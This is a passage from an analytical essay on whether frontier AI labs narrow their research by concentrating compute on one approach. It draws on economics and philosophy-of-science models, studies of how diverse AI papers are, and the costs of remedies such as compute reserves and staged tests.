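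After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, relative to the comparison fields. Other scientists published 8.6% more, and after five years this increase had made up for the decline. Their output of papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of these scientists had done little or no work in the field before. They used ideas from elsewhere to address the field's central questions, but they did not usually overturn its accepted views.

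Only three of the 452 dead scientists had sat on the main public funding panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure. They also found some evidence that fewer outsiders entered the field when the dead scientist's collaborators controlled funding or access to journals.

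The main lesson for AI labs is that outsiders need resources to enter a field. A biologist with a new idea could apply for a public grant after the leading figure had died, but a researcher at OpenAI or Meta needs chips from the managers who remain. When a lab loses its best-known dissenter, his collaborators may therefore produce less while no newcomers enter the field. New ideas have a better chance if the person who leaves chose the lab's main research direction and the successor thinks differently.

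Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a very different structure, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams do the work. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics than to most biology. LeCun and Silver are also still working, with about a billion dollars each, so they may still deter outsiders from challenging them in their own fields.

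### Who talks to reporters

The AI cases also rely on much weaker records than patents and publications. People who have left a lab can speak more freely than current employees, who may fear for their jobs or shares. But some former employees have a grievance, and others are raising money for a company built on the idea their old employer neglected.

An invented example shows how much this can skew a reporter's evidence even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose a reorganisation affects 100 researchers, of whom 30 lose resources and 70 keep what they had or gain. Fifteen of the 30 leave, and six of them talk to a reporter. Seven of the 70 leave, and one of them talks. The reporter hears seven accounts, six of which (86%) describe a loss, although only 30% of the researchers lost resources. To correct this, the reporter would have to put the same questions to people who stayed, not just interview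 more former employees.

Cuts are also easier to report than new projects. A team closes on a particular day and leaves people who want to talk about it, whereas labs have good reason to keep promising new projects secret. News coverage therefore probably exaggerates how much labs are narrowing their research. But it also misses the ideas that researchers decide not to propose, which hides some of the narrowing. If Seru is right about the inventors who stay, this second error could be the larger one.

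Companies' replies seldom settle the matter because they tend to be too general to contradict, as with Microsoft's statement that AI Frontiers would pursue the same goal. Companies do answer specifically when a report is easy to disprove. In November 2026, Alibaba denied that Zhou Hao, Qwen's head of post-training, had left and said it would sue the online publisher responsible for the report, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). If the denial is accurate, it shows that some reported departures never happen. The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage outlets from reporting real ones.

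Specific claims by former employees are still valuable. Jerry Tworek's failed requests for compute are good evidence about his own project, though not about the average project at OpenAI. Statements made before a dispute are better evidence, because the speaker could not have shaped them to justify what happened later. Lin described Alibaba's shortage of research compute about two months before he resigned, while he was still responsible for Qwen. But he had another reason to stress the shortage, because he was explaining why Chinese companies were unlikely to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic.

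## When concentration is a mistake

A lab that concentrates on one research path because a rival did, or because a new manager wanted it, may still be making the right choice. Critics have to show that it would do better by spreading its resources, and their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows which research path will lead furthest.
2. The main bet has diminishing returns, so losing a little compute does it little harm.
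3. A lab that neglects a path finds it hard to restart.
4. Labs copy one another, so the whole field narrows.

Uncertainty and diminishing returns are enough to justify giving some compute to an alternative. Research is hard to restart once it stops, which is a reason to do this before the main bet disappoints. Labs also copy one another, so a lab can't count on its rivals to explore the alternatives instead.

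### How good an alternative has to be

Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of reaching some goal if it spends everything on its main bet, and moving a tenth of the budget to an alternative lowers this to 57%. If p is the alternative's chance of reaching the same goal, and the two succeed or fail independently, the lab's chance of getting there by at least one route is

1 − (1 − 0.57)·(1 − p)

This is at least 60% when p is at least 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. The lab should therefore fund an alternative even if it will probably fail, as long as its chance of success is above that threshold. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

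| Assumption | Chance the alternative needs |
|---|---|
| Main bet falls to 57%, paths independent | 7% |
| Main bet falls in proportion to its budget, to 54% | 13% |
| Main bet needs nearly all the chips and falls to 40% | 33% |
| Main bet falls to 57%, but a shared problem stops both paths in 20% of cases | 10% |
| Main bet falls to 57%, and the alternative works only where the main bet fails | 3% |
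| Main bet falls to 57%, and the alternative fails whenever the main bet does | No chance is enough |
| Only the first of five labs gains, and the smaller budget doesn't slow this one | 1.5% |
| Only the first of five labs gains, and the smaller budget halves this one's chance of being first | 16% |

The case for funding the alternative depends heavily on diminishing returns. Without them, the alternative would need a 13% chance of success to be worth funding. If the lab needed nearly all its chips for one frontier run, few unproven ideas would be good enough to justify diverting them.

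To be a good hedge, the alternative also has to succeed in cases where the main bet fails. If both need a kind of data that doesn't exist, they fail together. A new optimiser for Transformers has this weakness. A dissenting programme is a better hedge because its hypothesis is most likely to be true when an assumption of the main bet is false.

Suppose that five equally strong labs are racing on the same main bet, which fails everywhere 40% of the time. A lab that spends its whole budget on that bet has a 12% chance of winning, a fifth of 60%. If it moves a tenth of its budget to an alternative, its chance of winning with the main bet falls to 11.4%, provided it is still as likely as the others to be first. If no other lab has the alternative, the lab also wins when the main bet fails everywhere and the alternative works. The alternative therefore needs a 1.5% chance of working in that case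 to make up for the lost 0.6 points. But if the smaller budget also halves the lab's chance of being first, its chance of winning with the main bet drops to 5.7%, and the alternative needs almost a 16% chance of working. Leaders who believe that a slightly smaller run would lose them the race are therefore right to require a much higher chance of success from an alternative.

The organisation theorist March (1991) models a more general version of this race in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He calls the search for new possibilities exploration and the refinement of existing methods exploitation. In his model, each organisation's performance is a random draw, and only the top performer wins. Against a single rival, a higher average always helps and variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, because the winner will probably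 have an unusually high result. Several independent projects can then beat one coordinated effort even if their average result is worse.

The reverse is true for an organisation trying not to come last. A lab that would lose its funding or customers after one bad model has good reason to prefer a predictable path, and Meta was in roughly that position before its Muse models. March also assumes that the organisations' results are independent. Labs that have all made the same bet would tend to fail together, which makes a different bet more valuable to the one lab that makes it.

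### Whether anyone can judge the odds

The history of science supports the claim that experts misjudge which path will succeed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Most geologists rejected the theory, but a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Similarly, in AI, OpenAI backed reasoning models when few people saw a reason to, and Google invented the Transformer without foreseeing how far a rival would take it.

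Such examples are selective, because people remember the neglected ideas that turned out to be right. Kitcher also mentions Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost every other chemist had abandoned it, and was wrong. A manager can fairly object that not knowing an idea's chances is no reason to put them at 7%. A lab could have a hundred proposals and none with a chance that high.

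The critics' best reply is that the lab can pay for small tests first, then fund only the ideas that look more likely to work afterwards. The dispute then depends on how much the lab can learn from a small test and whether anyone is allowed to run one.

A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, is often cited as evidence that scaling won't be enough. According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, AAAI (2025), which has a chapter on the diversity of research approaches. According to van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Academics have a smaller financial stake in language models, but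 they also have less access to the largest ones and more reason to want funding for other approaches.

In the year and a half or so since the survey, Epoch AI's capabilities index has kept rising, OpenAI's models have produced new results on open mathematical problems, and GPT-6 Astra has beaten specialised robot models in simulation. According to The Decoder, the 2025 report identified weaknesses including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and a grasp of physical reality. The robot results count against at least part of that list. Labs were still working on continual learning in 2026.

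These gains don't refute the majority view, because the question was about general intelligence and much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and new ways of using models, rather than from size alone. But respondents who expected current approaches to stall soon were probably wrong, and a survey done before these gains is weak evidence about how far the main bet will go. Even if the majority is right, the survey doesn't show which alternative, if any, has a 7% chance.

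### Diminishing returns and the division of work

Under the invented scaling law used earlier, cutting the main run's compute by a tenth raises the removable part of its loss by only about 0.5%. Scaling-focused leaders can object that loss is a poor guide to usefulness, and that the last part of a budget might bring the most valuable ability. But the next increase in compute would bring the same fall in loss somewhat later, a delay that matters a great deal in a close race and much less otherwise.

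Kitcher works out when a community should divide its effort between two methods. In his simplest case, the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers is p·(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to more people. Each researcher adds less than the one before. He assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed. With N researchers in all, the best number to put on the better method is

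n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and p is 0.6 for one method and 0.1 for the other. The formula assigns 68 people to the better method and 32 to the other, although the better one is six times as promising. The community's chance of success is then 66%, compared with just under 60% if everyone uses the better method. If k is only 0.01, the formula assigns more than 100 people to the better method, so nobody should work on the weaker one. Whether a lab should concentrate its researchers therefore depends on how close its main method is to saturation, and the same reasoning applies to chips.

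Some methods yield little until enough people work on them, after which returns rise steeply and then level off. Kitcher finds that the community should divide if each method can reach its full promise with less than half the workforce. If each method needs the entire workforce, everyone should join the better one. This also weakens the case against concentration, because a lab that spreads a tenth of its compute over ten ideas may give none of them enough to be viable.

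Researchers who follow their own interests may not divide themselves between methods in the best way. Suppose each wants a prize that goes at random to one of the people using the successful method. In the example with k at 0.05, someone who stays on the first method with the other 99 has a 0.60% chance of the prize, while someone who switches alone to the second has a 0.49% chance. So nobody switches, even though the community would gain if 32 people did. If the second method is more promising, the same desire for the prize can bring a community close to the best division, because each person's chance of winning falls as more people use the same method.

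Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help a method that needs a critical mass of researchers by moving a whole group to it at once. So the top-down control that lets a lab concentrate on one approach could also let it start an alternative with enough people to succeed.

His model assumes that everyone knows each method's chances of success and that researchers are equally able. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead treats research as exploring unknown terrain. In its simulations, mavericks, who avoid approaches others have tried, stimulate followers to produce more, and a mix of the two is ideal in many fields. This suggests that a few dissenters in a lab could help the people working on the main approach, provided the two groups can see each other's results.

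### Why neglected paths are hard to restart

A lab could accept all this and still plan to switch only if its main approach stalls. March explains that switching is harder than it sounds because practice makes an organisation better at what it already does, so each new comparison favours the familiar method a little more. An organisation can become so skilled at an inferior method that a better one never looks worth adopting.

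The available hardware can also narrow research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) draws on Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", the idea that a method's success depends on whether suitable chips, software and data happen to exist. Researchers introduced many of the key ideas of deep learning in the 1950s and 1980s, but these worked at scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to chips made for video games. Investment then went into equipment and data that suited deep learning, which put other methods at a greater disadvantage.

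A lab that drops a line of research can probably restart it easily if it concerns an optimiser, but not if it concerns a new architecture. Deep learning did recover from having few supporters, but this took decades and depended on a few people who kept working on it. OpenAI started a new robotics group about four years after closing the old one. The new group could build on general models that OpenAI had developed for other reasons, so it is weak evidence that a lab can revive research that needs its own code and specialists.

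A lab may also struggle to replace people who disagree with its main bet. March simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 questions. The organisation has a "code" of official beliefs. In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with a certain probability, while the code shifts toward the beliefs of those who are right more often than it is. When people adopt the code quickly, everyone soon shares the same beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and nothing improves after that. Slower adoption preserves disagreement long enough to improve the code.

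Some turnover helps an organisation whose members conform quickly. Recruits know less than the people they replace, but they are more likely to know something that isn't already in the code. If the right answers change over time, replacing a tenth of the staff each period keeps the code moderately accurate, while with no turnover it eventually becomes no more accurate than guessing.

These results depend on recruits who weren't chosen for agreeing with the code. A lab that replaces a departed dissenter with a believer in scaling gets little of the benefit. The model also leaves out experiments, the most direct way for a lab to discover its mistakes. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the simulation, finds that experimentation is very useful but that an organisation can do too much of it, and that low turnover is better than high.

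### Why labs crowd into the same area

Competition can lead researchers to crowd into the most promising area even when all of them judge it correctly. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) illustrates this with two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone has a 37.5% chance of solving either problem, while two working on the same problem have a combined chance of only 50%, because they partly duplicate each other's efforts.

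Suppose the "hot" problem is worth 300 and the other 180. If both researchers choose the hot one, they can expect to produce 150 in total, or 75 each. Splitting up would raise the expected total to 180, but the one who moved to the lesser problem could expect only 67.5, so neither moves. Leaving would mostly benefit the colleague who stays, who would no longer have a competitor.

Competition has two further effects over time. A valuable problem left open can still be solved later, but researchers hurry because someone else may solve it first. When someone does solve it, the others working on it have to move to new problems, and the winner doesn't bear the losses this causes them. In one rough calculation that leaves out these moves, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses over time could be much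 larger.

Their model deals with different problems rather than rival approaches to the same problem, so it fits a choice between coding agents and drug discovery better than a choice between Transformers and JEPA. The distortion also disappears in some cases, for example if researchers can switch between problems at no cost and don't get in each other's way.

Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition. In his model, stronger competition makes firms develop a greater variety of projects, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. If AI labs behaved like this, a field with five strong rivals would explore a greater variety of projects than a field with two. In Bryan and Lemus's (2017) model in *The direction of innovation*, however, firms race towards discoveries that are easy but less valuable. Theory alone therefore doesn't establish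 that rivalry narrows research.

Suppose five labs each reserve a tenth of their compute for an alternative with a 7% chance of success. If they choose five independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. If they all choose the same idea, and its success depends on the idea rather than the team, the chance remains 7%. Each lab reserves the same share of compute in both cases, so whether the labs choose different ideas can matter more than how much compute each one reserves.

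### Whether the field has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues provide the best-known historical measurement of the diversity of AI research. They collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, selected those about AI, and used a statistical model to sort their vocabulary into topics. They then measured how evenly papers are spread over topics, using measures that include the Herfindahl index, how different the topics are from one another, and a combination of the two.

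The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising from 2017 on the measures that account for the distribution of papers. Some of the team's checks showed a decline, but the main result was stagnation, which is milder than "narrowing" suggests. Papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on every measure, even in random samples of equal size. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft but also MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, although the estimates for single organisations were very uncertain. The data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

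More recent studies show a move towards language models. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) counted 16,193 papers on large language models at 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five AI conferences and journals from 2017 to 2025. At one of the five, which specialises in language, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, once the leading topic there, levelled off after 2019, and several narrower tasks stayed at a low level. These topics lost share because nearly all the growth was elsewhere.

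*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a shift between 2020 and 2025 from improving model architectures to combining perception, reasoning and interaction. It also found safety and robustness among the fastest-growing subjects, so attention didn't go only to making models more capable. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which sorted AI papers into 150 topics, suggests that deep learning's growing dominance may have overshadowed other research.

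These studies all find that papers have concentrated on one subject, but papers on the same subject can follow different research paths. For example, a proposal to replace the Transformer in language models would still count as a paper on language models. Some older topics, such as translation and grammar correction, have probably declined because general models can now do those tasks, rather than because researchers lacked resources.

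Similarity measures can also be misleading. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found an apparent sharp drop in diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of it disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases. There is therefore good evidence that more papers are about language models, but much weaker evidence that there are fewer competing ideas about how to build AI. None of this evidence covers work that labs keep secret.

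### Whether AI agents make exploration cheaper

If AI agents can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, a lab might explore many more ideas without taking resources from its main bet. The saving depends on how much of an experiment's cost is labour. In the periods Epoch AI examined, staff made up about 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and about 28% of Z.ai's. If agents had done all the staff's work for free, the same money would have bought only 34% more compute at MiniMax and 39% more at Z.ai. Agents also need chips to run, so the real gain would be smaller.

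Labour is still a serious obstacle for small teams. An agent that can build a training pipeline or tune the standard method for comparison would let two people run a test that used to take six. It would also make an abandoned line of research much easier to restart. It might save chip time too, by catching errors before a run starts or stopping hopeless runs early.

But compute still limits larger tests. Agents can make it practical to run a thousand small experiments, but the lab then has to divide the same chips among a larger number of promising ideas.

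Agents could also narrow the range of ideas. Thousands of copies of one model have learned from the same literature, so they resemble the fast learners in March's simulation, who soon all believe the same things. There is little sign of this so far outside computer science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. But most of those papers came from people who used language models as assistants, and a lab whose agents choose their own experiments could get a different result.

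### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to reserve a small share of compute. In the invented lab with 300 units, a tenth would be 30. Splitting this among the four smaller paths would add 7.5 units to each, while a convincing test takes 45. Giving it all to one new path would cover a full test only if the main team lent its tuned runs for comparison, which lowers the compute needed to 24 units. Taking all 30 units from the main bet would raise the removable part of its loss by about 0.7%.

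The larger drawback of concentrating resources is that other ideas have to wait, and the lab may choose the wrong one. Leaders can also use a reserve as an excuse while every path still has too few resources to be viable. OpenAI's promise to its safety researchers showed that a reserve may never reach the people it was meant for unless someone enforces it.

Having several independent sponsors protects ideas that one executive dislikes. Google's chip credits were an extreme version of this, and by David Luan's account they prevented a giant training run. The usual drawbacks are more bad projects, as Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts, and some duplicated work. A lab could limit these problems by giving two or three sponsors a fixed share of resources each and leaving the main training run alone. The sponsors would need different scientific views, which an executive who appoints all of them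 may not want.

Staged tests reduce the waste. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study of how the US Air Force should develop new equipment, recommends running several projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages. The case for this is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the final system. The strategy also depends on whether early work can substantially reduce the uncertainty.

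Suppose four approaches look equally good, exactly one of them will work, and a full-size run uses 100 units of compute. Choosing at random gives a 25% chance of success for 100 units. If a small test uses 5 units per approach and the tests together identify the right one 80% of the time, the lab has an 80% chance of success for 120 units. If they identify it only 30% of the time, the lab has a 30% chance for 120 units, which is no better per unit than choosing at random.

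Frontier AI meets most of Nelson's conditions, since training V-JEPA 2's largest encoder cost a tiny fraction of a run like GPT-4.5's. It may not meet the condition that early tests be informative, because a small test would have shown little of the Transformer's advantage over older networks. Comparing how each method improves across several model sizes would reduce the risk of a misleading test but require paying for more runs. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes continuing several approaches until a clear choice is possible, which in AI could take several model generations.

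Governments or foundations could also pay for research that labs neglect. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines through grants, prizes or tax incentives, funded partly by a levy on patent profits. Bryan and Lemus point out that correcting the direction of research is difficult because a policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A public funder could pay for convincing tests of neglected ideas for far less than a frontier training run costs. But it would have to choose the ideas without seeing the labs' unpublished results, and might spend years funding something a lab had already tried and abandoned.
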